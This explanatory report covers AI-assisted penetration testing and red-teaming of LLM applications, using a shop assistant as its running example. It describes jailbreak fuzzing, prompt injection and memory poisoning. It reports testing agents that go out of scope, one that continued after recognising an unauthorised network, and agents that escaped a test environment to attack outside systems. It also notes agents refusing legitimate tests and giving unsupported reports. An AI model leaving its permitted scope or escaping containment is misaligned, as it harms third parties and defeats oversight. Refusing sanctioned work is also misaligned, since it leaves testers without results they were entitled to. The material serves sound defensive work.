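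How well an AI agent runs the test depends on its model, tools and access, so the product's name is a poor guide to what a given run will achieve. TrustedSec also warns that an agent can spend a lot of effort on a false alarm, and that "runtime is not coverage". Logins, user roles and business rules still need deliberate tests, because an agent may run all night without ever logging in as a particular user.

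### An agent that attacks models

In May 2026, Help Net Security reported on an agent that Dreadnode built specifically to test AI models. *Redefining AI Red Teaming in the Agentic Era* (Dheekonda, Pearce and Landers, 2026) explains how it works. The operator types a goal in plain language, naming the target and the behaviour to look for. The agent chooses from more than 45 attack methods, 450 ways of altering a prompt and 130 ways of scoring a reply. It combines its choices in a Python script, runs it, and files the results with severity ratings.

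The operator can then ask for a multi-turn attack or a different alteration without repeating the goal. The operator can also overrule the grader's verdicts, and the totals update to match. Because the agent's script is ordinary code, another tester can read it and rerun it without the agent.

Most of this work is setting up a fuzzer. The agent's catalogue includes attacks on tools and on multi-agent systems, but the published trial used neither. Its target was Meta's Llama Scout model with no application around it, and its 68 goals concerned harmful content and bias. The trial therefore provides no evidence about whether the agent could find a missing ownership check.

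Even for a bare model, the reported success rate of 85% is too high. It matches 573 findings from 674 attacks, but the grader classed 253 of those attacks as refusals. The counts add up only if 152 of the refusals were also counted as low-severity findings. Full jailbreaks made up 59.5%. The same model, Kimi K2, wrote the attacks and graded the replies, and the paper doesn't report how often the grader was wrong.

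The trial took about three hours. Dheekonda and colleagues say such work used to take weeks, though they didn't time anyone doing it the old way. They expect a full assessment with the agent to take days. Dheekonda told Help Net Security that skilled people are still better at long chains of reasoning, context-dependent social engineering, new combinations of flaws, and unfamiliar types of targets. Nobody has formally compared the agent with experts, but as one of its developers, Dheekonda has little reason to exaggerate its weaknesses.

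The agent also sometimes refuses to write an attack because its underlying model mistakes a legitimate test for a harmful request, especially on subjects such as self-harm. A stored list of prompts doesn't have this problem. The tester has to check which tests the agent skipped, or the report may list them as attacks that the target withstood.

### Forty testers, with and without an LLM

The best evidence on how agents and people work together comes from tests on an ordinary computer network, and the reported targets included no LLM applications. In *Beyond Automation*, Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) surveyed 167 people with penetration testing experience and then ran a controlled experiment with 40 testers.

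In the survey, 95.2% of respondents had used LLM tools for penetration testing in the past year. More than half of these users mainly used general coding agents such as Claude Code, while only 8.8% mainly used a chat window. For analysing vulnerabilities and choosing what to attack, 92.9% used an LLM in at least a quarter of cases, but only 44.2% thought it could do this work with little or no checking.

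The researchers also asked respondents to suppose that an agent could technically do the whole test. Even then, 85% would keep people involved. The most common reason, chosen by 65.5% of this group, was to control risk and keep the test within safe limits. But 53.5% cited checking the results and 40.8% cited attack decisions and understanding the environment, although respondents were meant to assume that the agent could do the technical work. The 85% may therefore partly reflect doubts about that assumption. Penetration testers also have an obvious interest in keeping people involved. About 96% of the responses came from internet addresses in mainland China, so opinion elsewhere may differ.

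Yu and colleagues paired testers with similar experience and randomly chose one of each pair to have access to Claude Code, running on the Chinese model DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash. The other could not use an LLM. Each tester had eight hours to test an identical copy of the network, starting with one address and a list of permitted targets. A few machines were accessible from the internet, and the rest were in internal networks that testers could reach only by first breaking into something else.

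Experts checked every reported finding against the evidence and scored it from 1 (harmless information) to 8 (complete control of a machine). The researchers also ran the same agent once without a person.

| | With an LLM (20 people) | Without an LLM (20 people) | Agent alone (one run) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid findings, mean | 15.3 | 5.6 | 22 |
| Score, mean | 65.95 | 26.75 | 76 |
| Highest score | 135 | 158 | 76 |
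| Runs with a finding on an internal machine | 13 of 20 | 3 of 20 | 0 of 1 |
| Runs that went out of scope | 15 of 20 | 2 of 20 | 1 of 1 |
| Out-of-scope actions, total | 505 | 8 | 73 |

The person with the LLM had both more findings and a higher score in 18 of the 20 pairs, which is strong evidence that the LLM helped on this network. It seems to have helped weaker performers most. Half of the people without it made two findings or fewer, but the highest score of all also came from someone without it. The ban may have made the gap look larger than it would be in practice. If the participants resembled the people in the survey, nearly all of those banned from using an LLM normally worked with one.

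Of the 128 distinct findings in the full catalogue, 46 appeared in both groups, 58 only in the group with the LLM, and 16 only in the group without it. Those 16 included ten of high severity and one critical. The remaining eight came only from the agent working alone.

Of the 13 people with the LLM who got into the internal networks, 12 entered through the same finance application. Two of the three people who got in without an LLM used a network gateway, and nobody with the LLM got in that way. The four fuzzing tools that broke mostly the same scenarios also used attacking models from the same family. Hiring a second tester with the same agent may therefore add less than hiring one who works differently.

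The LLM also created more work for the experts who checked the findings. They had 411 reported findings to check from people who had the LLM, compared with 139 from people without it. The rejection rates differed much less. Experts rejected 25.5% of the findings from people with the LLM, and the published totals imply that they rejected about 19% of the others. Some reports named the wrong machine, and one draft described an account takeover that nobody had demonstrated.

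### What were the 1,131 interventions for?

All 20 people with the LLM began by giving it the whole task. They then intervened 1,131 times in total, each person about once every eight or nine minutes. Yu and colleagues classified each intervention by its purpose and recorded whether the agent then switched to another line of attack or added one. The counts by purpose add up to more than 1,131 because one message could have several purposes.

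| What the person did | Interventions | Agent then changed course |
|---|---|---|
| Steered it to a target, method or next step | 544 | 45% |
| Set a limit or stopped an action | 243 | 46% |
| Gave it information | 196 | 26% |
| Approved a proposal | 193 | 16% |
| Asked for information or verification | 146 | 18% |
| Pointed out an error | 40 | 20% |

In just over half of the cases, the agent had paused to wait for an answer. People usually told it what to do next rather than just approving its proposal. When they interrupted without being asked, they were much more likely to set a limit or stop something.

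One participant's agent got stuck on a content management system, so the participant told it to go back to the finance application, and from there it reached the internal network. The agent working alone kept attacking the content management system. It scored 76 without getting any further into the network because it collected many valid findings. Another participant's agent reported that it had run out of attacks, but it got in after the participant told it to keep looking. A third participant accepted a similar report and stopped.

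Yu and colleagues conclude that people and LLMs together can get further than either alone. That is plausible, but one run of the agent alone is weak evidence for it. Seven of the 20 people using the same agent also failed to reach an internal machine, so if the agent alone had the same success rate, a single run would fail 35% of the time. Some of the human steering was also simple enough to automate. For example, an instruction to change target after an hour without progress might have made the agent move on from the content management system.

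### Leaving the agreed scope

An out-of-scope action is one against a system that the owner didn't agree to have tested. Yu and colleagues counted each operation on an unauthorised machine and each scan of an unauthorised part of the network as one action. Four participants accounted for 87% of the 505 out-of-scope actions by people with the LLM. But excluding those four and their partners, 11 of 16 people with the LLM still went out of scope, compared with two of 16 without it.

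Most people without an LLM never got far enough into the network to discover other parts of it, which may explain some of this difference. It can't explain all of it, since the agent working alone went out of scope 73 times without reaching an internal machine.

The agents had received the limits in writing. In one run, the participant asked the agent to check its connection to two permitted parts of the network. The agent found a third and tested that too. In another run, the agent suggested an unauthorised network as one of several options and the participant chose it. The agent later recognised that the network wasn't on the original list, but continued because the participant had approved it. Having the participant present didn't prevent this violation, and the participant's answer made it worse.

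The survey suggests that straying from scope or safe limits becomes more of a problem as people hand over more of the work. Among respondents who usually gave the LLM a goal and let it plan the steps, 43.3% listed this among their most frequent problems, compared with between 5.6% and 25.9% in the three groups that delegated less. One respondent said that limits can disappear when the agent shortens its record of a long session, and it may not follow them consistently even when they remain.

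Yu and colleagues recommend enforcing the test's scope with software, for example by routing all of the agent's traffic through a proxy that blocks unauthorised addresses. For an ordinary network, this is much safer than stating the scope in a prompt. Testers can limit the agent's speed and its use of destructive commands in the same way.

A proxy that filters the agent's traffic isn't enough when the target is an LLM application, because the application can contact other systems itself. Suppose the agent persuades the shop's assistant to email a real customer. The agent sends only a permitted request to the chat endpoint, and the shop's own server sends the email. The same problem arises if the assistant can contact a payment company that hasn't agreed to the test. It is safest to test a copy of the shop whose tools can't reach real customers, real money or other companies' systems.

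### Agents against professionals

Lin, Jones and colleagues (2025), in *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing*, compared ten professionals with several agents. The people and agents worked separately to test a real university network of about 8,000 computers, again not an LLM application. The researchers' own agent, ARTEMIS, has a supervisor that plans the work and assigns tasks to other agents, up to eight at once in these runs. A separate part tries to reproduce each finding before submitting it.

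The better of two versions of ARTEMIS came second overall, and nine of its 11 findings were valid. Lin and colleagues scored findings for technical difficulty as well as severity; ARTEMIS would have come third on the number of valid findings alone. The winning professional had studied the network extensively before the timed test began.

The study's ranking could easily change, since it rests on ten people and a few single runs, but its details are often useful. The same model, GPT-5, beat five of the ten professionals when it ran inside ARTEMIS, two inside OpenAI's Codex, and none inside a third framework. Claude Code refused the task, although the same underlying model did it inside ARTEMIS. A test of one agent therefore can't establish what its model can do.

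Lin and colleagues put the cost of one version of ARTEMIS at $18 an hour, compared with $60 for a professional. But that version came seventh, and only six of its 11 findings were valid. The version that came second cost $59 an hour, about the same as the professional.

The agents made some mistakes that a person would have avoided. ARTEMIS reported that default passwords had worked because the server answered with code 200, but the server had only sent it back to the login page. It also struggled with graphical pages. Eight of the ten professionals found a way to control a Windows machine through a remote-access page, while ARTEMIS reported minor faults in the same page and moved on. Given hints, it could find this flaw and three others it had missed, so it seems to have had more trouble spotting flaws than exploiting them.

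Working from the command line helped the AI agent ARTEMIS find a flaw that no person had reported. The flaw was on an old server with encryption so outdated that modern browsers refused to open its page. The professionals who tried gave up, but ARTEMIS got in by using curl with the option that skips certificate checks.

None of the agents in this study went out of scope. A researcher watched each one throughout and could stop it, while a member of the university's IT staff monitored the network. The permitted area was also very large, so the agents had plenty to attack without leaving it. The two studies differ in too many ways to show whether supervision explains their different results. Lin and colleagues' test was also easier than a real attack, because the IT staff knew about it and allowed actions they would normally have blocked.

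A third comparison, OWASP Gen AI Security Project's *LLM Exploit Generation Guide 2.0* (2026), covers attacks on live targets by autonomous agents and by people guiding an AI. Attackers needed less expertise with either approach, but they still needed some. The autonomous agents were often noisy and repetitive, while guided attacks could be quieter. Noise matters less when the shop has agreed to the test, but it can still trigger rate limits that spoil the results.

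### What would carry over to the shop?

The parts of the shop around the model are ordinary software, so agents should be useful there. CodeWall's agent has already found a serious flaw of this kind in McKinsey's assistant. TrustedSec points out that custom applications have often had little sustained attention from attackers, because a flaw in one company's software can't be reused against thousands of others. With agents, it takes less effort to examine custom software such as a shop's own refund function, which was once hardly worth an outsider's time.

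An agent can also do some of the tedious preparation. Walton says a tester can now ask a model to write the code that connects a testing tool to a client's application. A careful tester would still check that connection with a control message, given ARTEMIS's mistake with the login page.

The headline numbers are much less likely to carry over to the shop. Yu and colleagues' network had dozens of flaws across many machines, which favors a tool that can try many things quickly, while the shop has one assistant with two tools. An LLM might still triple the number of findings there, but this experiment gives no reason to expect that.

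An agent also gets clearer feedback when testing a network than when testing a chatbot. On a network, it can usually check its own progress, because a stolen password either opens an account or doesn't. If a shop's chatbot falsely reports that it issued a refund and the agent believes it, the agent will plan its next steps as if the refund had been paid. An agent testing the chatbot therefore needs access to the shop's payment records.

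Text from the target can also hijack the agent, as it can hijack a model that operates a web scanner. A chatbot gives an attacker more chances to do this, because the testing agent reads every reply before choosing its next action. Lin and colleagues watched for such attacks on the university network and saw none succeed, but probably few of the machines there replied with paragraphs of text.

The finding about scope is the most likely to apply. None of these studies compares people, agents and mixed teams on a complete LLM application, so we still don't know how much a person would add to an agent when testing one.

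### Is the human role a passing stage?

Much of the help that people gave in these experiments may soon be unnecessary. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash failed to reach an internal machine by itself, but stronger models exist. Kovacs (2026), in *UK's Hardest AI Hacking Test Doesn't Survive Its First Round*, reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 and GPT-6.2 Astra beat the hardest cyber range (a practice network) that the UK AI Security Institute has built. GPT-Red has made similar progress in writing prompt injections.

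*SoK* (Lbath, Suri and colleagues, 2026) rates the autonomy of agents that search ordinary software for vulnerabilities by how much work they leave to people. The scale runs from A0, where the system contributes nothing, to A5, where it chooses its own targets and works on many of them over long periods. At A3, a person still prepares each target or helps when the agent gets stuck, which is roughly what the participants in *Beyond Automation* did. At A4, the agent needs no help with a given target.

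By October 2025, agents had found, confirmed and repaired vulnerabilities in real software without human intervention. Within months, models that anyone can download reached similar autonomy in finding and confirming them. So it would be unwise to build a job around helping agents when they get stuck. But Lbath and colleagues allow a person to check the results afterwards without lowering the rating, and they exclude breaking into live systems from their assessment. Their evidence therefore concerns technical skill and doesn't settle who should be responsible for a test.

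The case for a lasting human role is that an attack needs the shop's permission. An agent may become better than any person at attacking the shop, but the shop still has to decide whether to allow the attack, which systems it covers and how much disruption is acceptable, because skill doesn't give the agent the right to make those decisions.

This argument is sound, but it justifies less human work than it may seem to. The shop could make most of these decisions before the test and answer a few questions during it, so it doesn't need someone to intervene every nine minutes. Some of the interventions that set limits or gave approval also weren't decisions about permission. One participant stopped an agent because guessing passwords was taking too long. A good agent could learn to stop in such cases, and it might also recognise an out-of-scope address more reliably than a tired person.

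However, the limits could be harder to enforce on more capable agents. In July 2026, according to Lbath and colleagues, agents that OpenAI was evaluating used a previously unknown vulnerability to leave their test environment. They then attacked several outside systems, including those of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. A testing agent may also be able to break the proxy that a shop relies on to contain it.

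## How is the work divided in an actual assessment?

A tester working for the shop has a few days, a budget and a list of systems the shop allows them to attack. Published procedures and testing firms' accounts of their methods give some idea of which jobs testers do themselves and which they leave to tools.

### OWASP's eight phases

OWASP's *GenAI Red Teaming Manual Version 1.0* (2026), published on 20 October, divides a test into planning, reconnaissance, attack surface mapping, exploitation, persistence, impact assessment, reporting and remediation. NeuralTrust (2026), a security company that contributed to the manual, described each phase in July, when the manual was still a draft open for public comment, so the final version may differ in places from that description.

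In the planning phase, the team sets its objectives, assembles people with the right skills and agrees on rules of engagement, which define what the testers may do. During reconnaissance, testers gather information about the target. They may, for example, infer which family of models it uses from the way it refuses unsafe requests. They then map every point where someone can reach or influence the system, which for the shop would include the comment form under the help pages. They compare this map with lists of known threats to produce a test plan.

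In the exploitation phase, testers carry out attacks such as prompt injection, jailbreaks and poisoning documents that the model retrieves. In the persistence phase, they check whether an attack can outlast a single chat. If the shop's assistant kept notes on its customers, for example, an attacker might plant a note saying that Dana is a manager. During impact assessment, testers determine which data the attack exposed, how far the damage could spread and how severe it is.

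For the reporting phase, NeuralTrust lists measures such as the attack success rate, the false-positive rate and pass@k, which is normally the chance that at least one of k attempts works. During remediation, the team pairs each confirmed attack with a way of detecting it. The attack also becomes a regression test, which developers rerun after every change to check that an old fault hasn't returned.

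Neither OWASP's summary nor NeuralTrust's account assigns these phases to people or tools. Some of the assignments are fairly obvious, since a program can't agree to rules of engagement on the shop's behalf, and regression tests are too repetitive to keep rerunning by hand. According to Resilient Cyber's *Implementing GenAI Red Teaming*, OWASP's earlier guide recommended tools for evaluating the model, for speed and consistency. OWASP AI Exchange's *AI security testing* leaves the choice open, describing test execution as "manual or automated".

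OWASP's *GenAI Red Team Lab*, a companion to the manual, contains practice targets and attack code and lists tools by the manual's phases. It uses garak for broad scans and Promptfoo for scans that developers can repeat as regression tests. One sample script attacks a practice chatbot through the web interface instead of querying the model directly, so that the test includes the system prompt.

### What testing firms say they do

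TrustedSec's "primarily manual" assessment includes attempts to trigger authorization violations through prompts, some of which exploit excessive agency. The firm also promises to trace findings to their root causes, so that the client can fix those and not just the symptoms. Since the assessment is only "primarily" manual, it may also include some automation, such as Walton's LLMHaxor.

Cobalt, a firm that sells penetration tests as a service, describes a more explicit mixture of manual and automated work. Its testers may use Burp Suite or ZAP to examine the web application around the model. They then talk to the assistant through its normal interface, and use custom scripts and prompt frameworks to probe it systematically. For ordinary websites, Cobalt's *Web Methodologies* places tests for broken access control in a manual phase meant to find what scanners miss.

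Cobalt's *AI and LLM Pentest*, a sales page, claims that scanners "cannot reason about" problems such as prompt injection and excessive agency. The claim is fair for traditional scanners but too broad for automation in general, given what testing agents and trained attackers can now do. In August 2026, Cobalt began selling an autonomous penetration test. It presents the test as a way to cover more of a client's applications, alongside human-led tests for clients who must meet compliance rules (Cobalt, 2026).

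These accounts come from companies describing their own services, and none gives the hours that people and tools spend on each task. Two firms could both call their testing "manual" while automating quite different amounts of it. A buyer choosing between them should ask who writes the attacks, who checks the results and what evidence each finding will include.

### The June 2026 survey

In June 2026 the press reported that security professionals had lost faith in automated testing, with headlines such as *Trust in Automated AI Vulnerability Scanning Collapses to 9%, New Study Finds* (Infosecurity Magazine, 2026) and *Less than one in ten of cybersecurity pros trust AI testing tools* (Fadilpašić, 2026). The 9% figure comes from Cobalt's survey of 455 security leaders and practitioners for its *AI and Pentesting Pulse Report 2026* (2026).

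According to Infosecurity Magazine, 9% of organisations rely entirely on AI automation for testing, down from 29% in a similar survey a year earlier. This figure doesn't measure trust, because an organisation can trust a tool with much of the work and still want a person involved. In the same article, 47% of respondents preferred a hybrid of people and AI, and 47% of organisations used automation for low-risk environments. With the 9%, these add up to 103%, so either some respondents fell into more than one group or one of the figures is wrong.

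The survey also found that 78% of security teams had experienced false negatives, which are real flaws that automated tools missed. A team could be counted after a single missed flaw, so the figure doesn't measure how often the tools fail. Cobalt's page gives no comparable figure for human testers, who also miss flaws.

Cobalt had a commercial interest in buyers preferring a combination of people and automation, because it already sold human-led tests and was about to launch an automated one. The drop of 20 percentage points is still large and probably reflects some real disappointment. It is reasonable evidence of what buyers wanted in mid-2026, but poor evidence of what the tools could find.

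### One finding from start to finish

The following example shows how work might pass between a person and tools at the shop. All its numbers are invented.

The tester opens accounts as Dana and Sam on a copy of the shop and places an order in each. Sam's order, number 2077, is for a teapot, with a delivery note asking the courier to leave it behind the green bins. Logged in as Dana, the tester tells the assistant that order 2077 is a birthday present and asks when it will arrive. The assistant declines three times. On the fourth attempt, in a new chat, it gives the delivery date, Sam's address and the note about the bins. The tester planted that note in Sam's order, so the application must have read the order to repeat it.

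Next, the tester tries to get the order without the assistant. The shop's order page loads its details from an address ending in `/api/orders/2077`. The tester uses Burp's Repeater to request that address with Dana's cookie, and the server returns a 403. The website checks who owns an order, but the assistant's route to the same data apparently doesn't. The tester suspects the tool call and checks the server log, which shows that during Dana's chat the model called `lookup_order` with the number 2077 and the function returned the whole order.

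MDSec's *Large Language Models*, a page advertising the firm's penetration tests, explains why such gaps arise. The code that connects a model to company systems is often new and barely tested. Developers may also have assumed that only internal programs would call the APIs behind it, but customers can now reach them through a prompt.

The tester already has enough evidence to report the flaw. To find out how easily an attacker could exploit it, the tester writes five requests by hand and has a model expand them to thirty wordings. Some describe the order as a gift, some claim to come from a courier or a relative, and some are in French. A fuzzing tool sends each wording in ten separate conversations, making 300 requests.

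The tester needs to show the grader what counts as a failure in this test. Promptfoo's *OWASP Red Teaming* describes a setting that lets the tester supply sample replies, each with the correct verdict and a reason. "I can't discuss that order" would pass, and a reply containing Sam's address would fail.

The grader flags 24 of the 300 replies. A short program then compares all 300 with Sam's order record and finds real details in 18, all of which the grader had flagged. In the other six flagged replies, the assistant had made up a delivery date. The attack success rate is therefore 18 out of 300, or 6%. The tester also checks the server log for the remaining 282 requests, because `lookup_order` may have returned Sam's order without the model repeating it.

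The 6% is an average across wordings whose success rates differed widely. Three of the gift wordings worked 15 times in a total of 30 attempts, while the other 27 wordings worked three times in 270. A real attacker would soon settle on the gift story and need about two attempts per order. The shop numbers its orders in sequence, so the attacker could work through them and collect the addresses of many customers.

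That last point determines the severity, and the tester can show this without collecting anyone's address. The tester reports one finding, a missing ownership check in `lookup_order`, with the log entry, the three best wordings and their success rates. The notes for *AblitaFuzzer*, a tool for fuzzing models, recommend keeping a proxy log, which also records the time of each attack.

### Retesting a check in code

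The shop's developer repairs the function:

```
def lookup_order(order_id, session):
    order = orders.find(order_id)
    if order is None or order.customer_id != session.customer_id:
        return "No order found"
    return order
```

The model still supplies the order number, but the application supplies the session from Dana's cookie. If the model also supplied the customer's identity, an attacker could get it to supply Sam's. The function also returns the same response for another customer's order as for one that doesn't exist, so an attacker can't use it to find out which order numbers are real.

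A tester can read these lines and see that no wording of a chat message will change the comparison. A few exact tests then confirm that the code works as it appears to. Dana's session should return Dana's order, which shows that the repair hasn't broken the assistant for honest customers. It should return "No order found" for Sam's order and for a number that doesn't exist, and a call without a valid session should fail. These tests take less than a second and don't involve the model.

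The tester should also send the three best wordings through the chat again, in case the running assistant still uses the old function. Reading the code also helps the tester find other routes to the same data. If `issue_refund` or a search function reads orders without checking the owner, tests of `lookup_order` will all pass while the shop still leaks order data.

### Retesting a changed prompt or filter

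Suppose the shop instead tells the assistant in the system prompt never to discuss another customer's order. The assistant will probably refuse more often, but `lookup_order` will still return Sam's order whenever the model calls it for that order.

The tester now has to measure a success rate. If the same 300 requests produce nine successes instead of 18, the prompt may have helped, but the drop is just short of statistical significance at the usual 5% level, even if every request is treated as independent. The tester would need about 750 requests before the change and 750 after it to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 6% to 3%. If all 300 requests fail, the 3/n rule puts the average success rate of those thirty wordings below about 1%, so a busy shop could still have leaks.

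The result also covers only those thirty wordings, which the shop's developer may have been looking at while writing the new instruction. In *Jailbreaker*, Gupta (2026) describes how a model usually seems to behave better after a change to a prompt or guardrail, until "a slightly different prompt lands" and it fails again. Gupta, of the security firm SpecterOps, built a tool for repeating such tests because most people were judging these changes by intuition. Repeating the same tests doesn't cover new wordings, so the new version also needs fresh attacks. These could come from an adaptive tool or from a person who reads the new instruction and looks for a way around it, perhaps by telling the assistant that Sam and Dana share an account.

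A filter that searches replies for other customers' addresses needs the same treatment, even though it is code. An attacker can ask the assistant to translate the address into French or spell it backwards. The ownership check is different because it stops Sam's order from reaching the model.

Sometimes the fault lies in a model that the client doesn't control. Infosecurity Magazine reports that clients had fixed only 38% of the LLM vulnerabilities found in Cobalt's tests, the lowest share for any type of system. Gunter Ollman, Cobalt's chief technology officer, mostly blames problems inside the models, which security staff often can't fix directly. In a company press release, he recommends continuous testing, which Cobalt sells, and blocking the models' access to data. Blocking access is the better option for the shop, because the repaired `lookup_order` protects Sam even if the model is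 just as easy to fool.

Both kinds of retest can go into the shop's release process, but they need different rules. A failed ownership test should stop a release every time. But if a sampled prompt works 1% of the time and the shop sends it ten times before each release, it will succeed at least once before roughly one release in ten. Developers may dismiss that as a glitch, especially if the next run passes. It makes more sense to track the success rate over many releases and run a larger sample when the model or the system prompt changes.

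### Who leads each task

For a test like the shop's, this would be a reasonable starting point:

| Task | Who leads | Who supports | Why |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scoping | The tester and the client | A model can draft the plan | Only the client can permit an attack on its systems |
| Mapping | A proxy, a crawler or an agent | The tester questions staff | Tools record requests quickly but may miss pages and unwritten rules |
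| First discovery | The tester | An agent or a stock scan | Someone has to recognise that a normal-looking reply breaks the shop's rules |
| Variation | A fuzzing tool | The tester chooses the starting ideas | Rates take hundreds of requests to measure |
| Grading | A program that checks records, or a grader if there are none | The tester reads the flagged replies | Replies can be false or misleading |
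| Impact | The tester | Scripts and server logs | The tester has to prove the harm without causing it |
| Severity | The client, advised by the tester | A model can estimate losses | The client bears the loss |
| Retest | Exact tests for code; a fuzzing tool and the tester for prompts | The developer explains the change | A code check gives a definite answer, while a prompt changes only a probability |

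The third row is the most debatable. An agent with both accounts and a description of the shop's rules might well have found the missing check by itself, so a tester with a good agent should start it on the first day.

Practitioners also disagree about whether people or tools should go first. An open course by 0x4d31 recommends that people find attack patterns specific to the application and then turn them into automated tests. 8kSec, a training company, treats garak as a "fast, wide first pass" and has a person investigate whatever fails. The red-teaming guide from Japan's AI Safety Institute starts with individual prompts, moves on to the whole system, and uses both tools and manual work in the attack stage.

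For the shop, a stock scan could run unattended overnight, so there is little reason to delay it. But it probably wouldn't find the leak, because a public list of prompts doesn't include a request for order 2077.

### What changes the split

**Time to check results.** If the tester needs three minutes for each flagged reply, the 24 in the example take a little over an hour. The 590 alarms in the earlier refund example would take nearly 30 hours, most of a working week. Few teams seem ready for that. *AI pentesting in 2026* (2026) reports a June survey of 158 practitioners by Pentest-Tools.com, which sells testing tools. All used AI-assisted tools, but only 20.3% had a workflow for sorting large numbers of AI-generated findings. A team without such a workflow should limit its fuzzing to what it can check, or first write a program that compares replies with the records.

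NVISO notes that the choice of attack strategy depends partly on the budget, because some strategies use a lot of tokens before they become useful. The 300 stored requests need about 600 model calls, one for each reply and one for each verdict. An adaptive search that started from the same requests and continued for ten turns each would need about 9,000, since every turn also requires a new attack. Those extra calls could be worthwhile if the stored wordings had all failed, but three of them already work half the time.

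If the shop's rate limit is ten messages a minute for each customer, the stored requests take half an hour and the adaptive search takes five hours. The tester can check that the limit works, then ask the shop to lift it for the test accounts. If the shop refuses, a few messages chosen carefully by a person become more useful than a large number sent by a tool.

The locked-down client machines that Walton described hamper adaptive attacks and model-based grading much more than they hamper simple repetition. The tester can prepare the thirty wordings beforehand, send them with an ordinary script, and compare the replies with the order record without a second model.

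If the grader runs on an outside company's server, that company receives every reply it judges, including any address or system prompt that the attack exposed. This is a minor concern when the test uses a copy of the shop with invented customers. On the live system, the replies could contain real customers' details, so the tester needs either the client's permission or a grader that runs locally. A small local grader will probably make more mistakes, which leaves the tester more to check.

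**Live side effects.** Looking up an order changes nothing, but 300 refund attempts on the live shop could cost it a lot of money, so they belong on a copy. So does any test by an agent that might leave the agreed scope. If the client can't provide a copy, ITU Online's *LLM Security Testing* recommends reducing the system's privileges during the test. It also recommends a written plan with the people to contact and the steps for undoing changes and stopping the test.

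A copy can differ from the live shop. For example, it may use an older model or lack the latest customer comments. After the bulk run, the tester can try the best two or three attacks by hand on the live assistant, using orders they placed themselves and with someone at the shop ready to cancel a refund.
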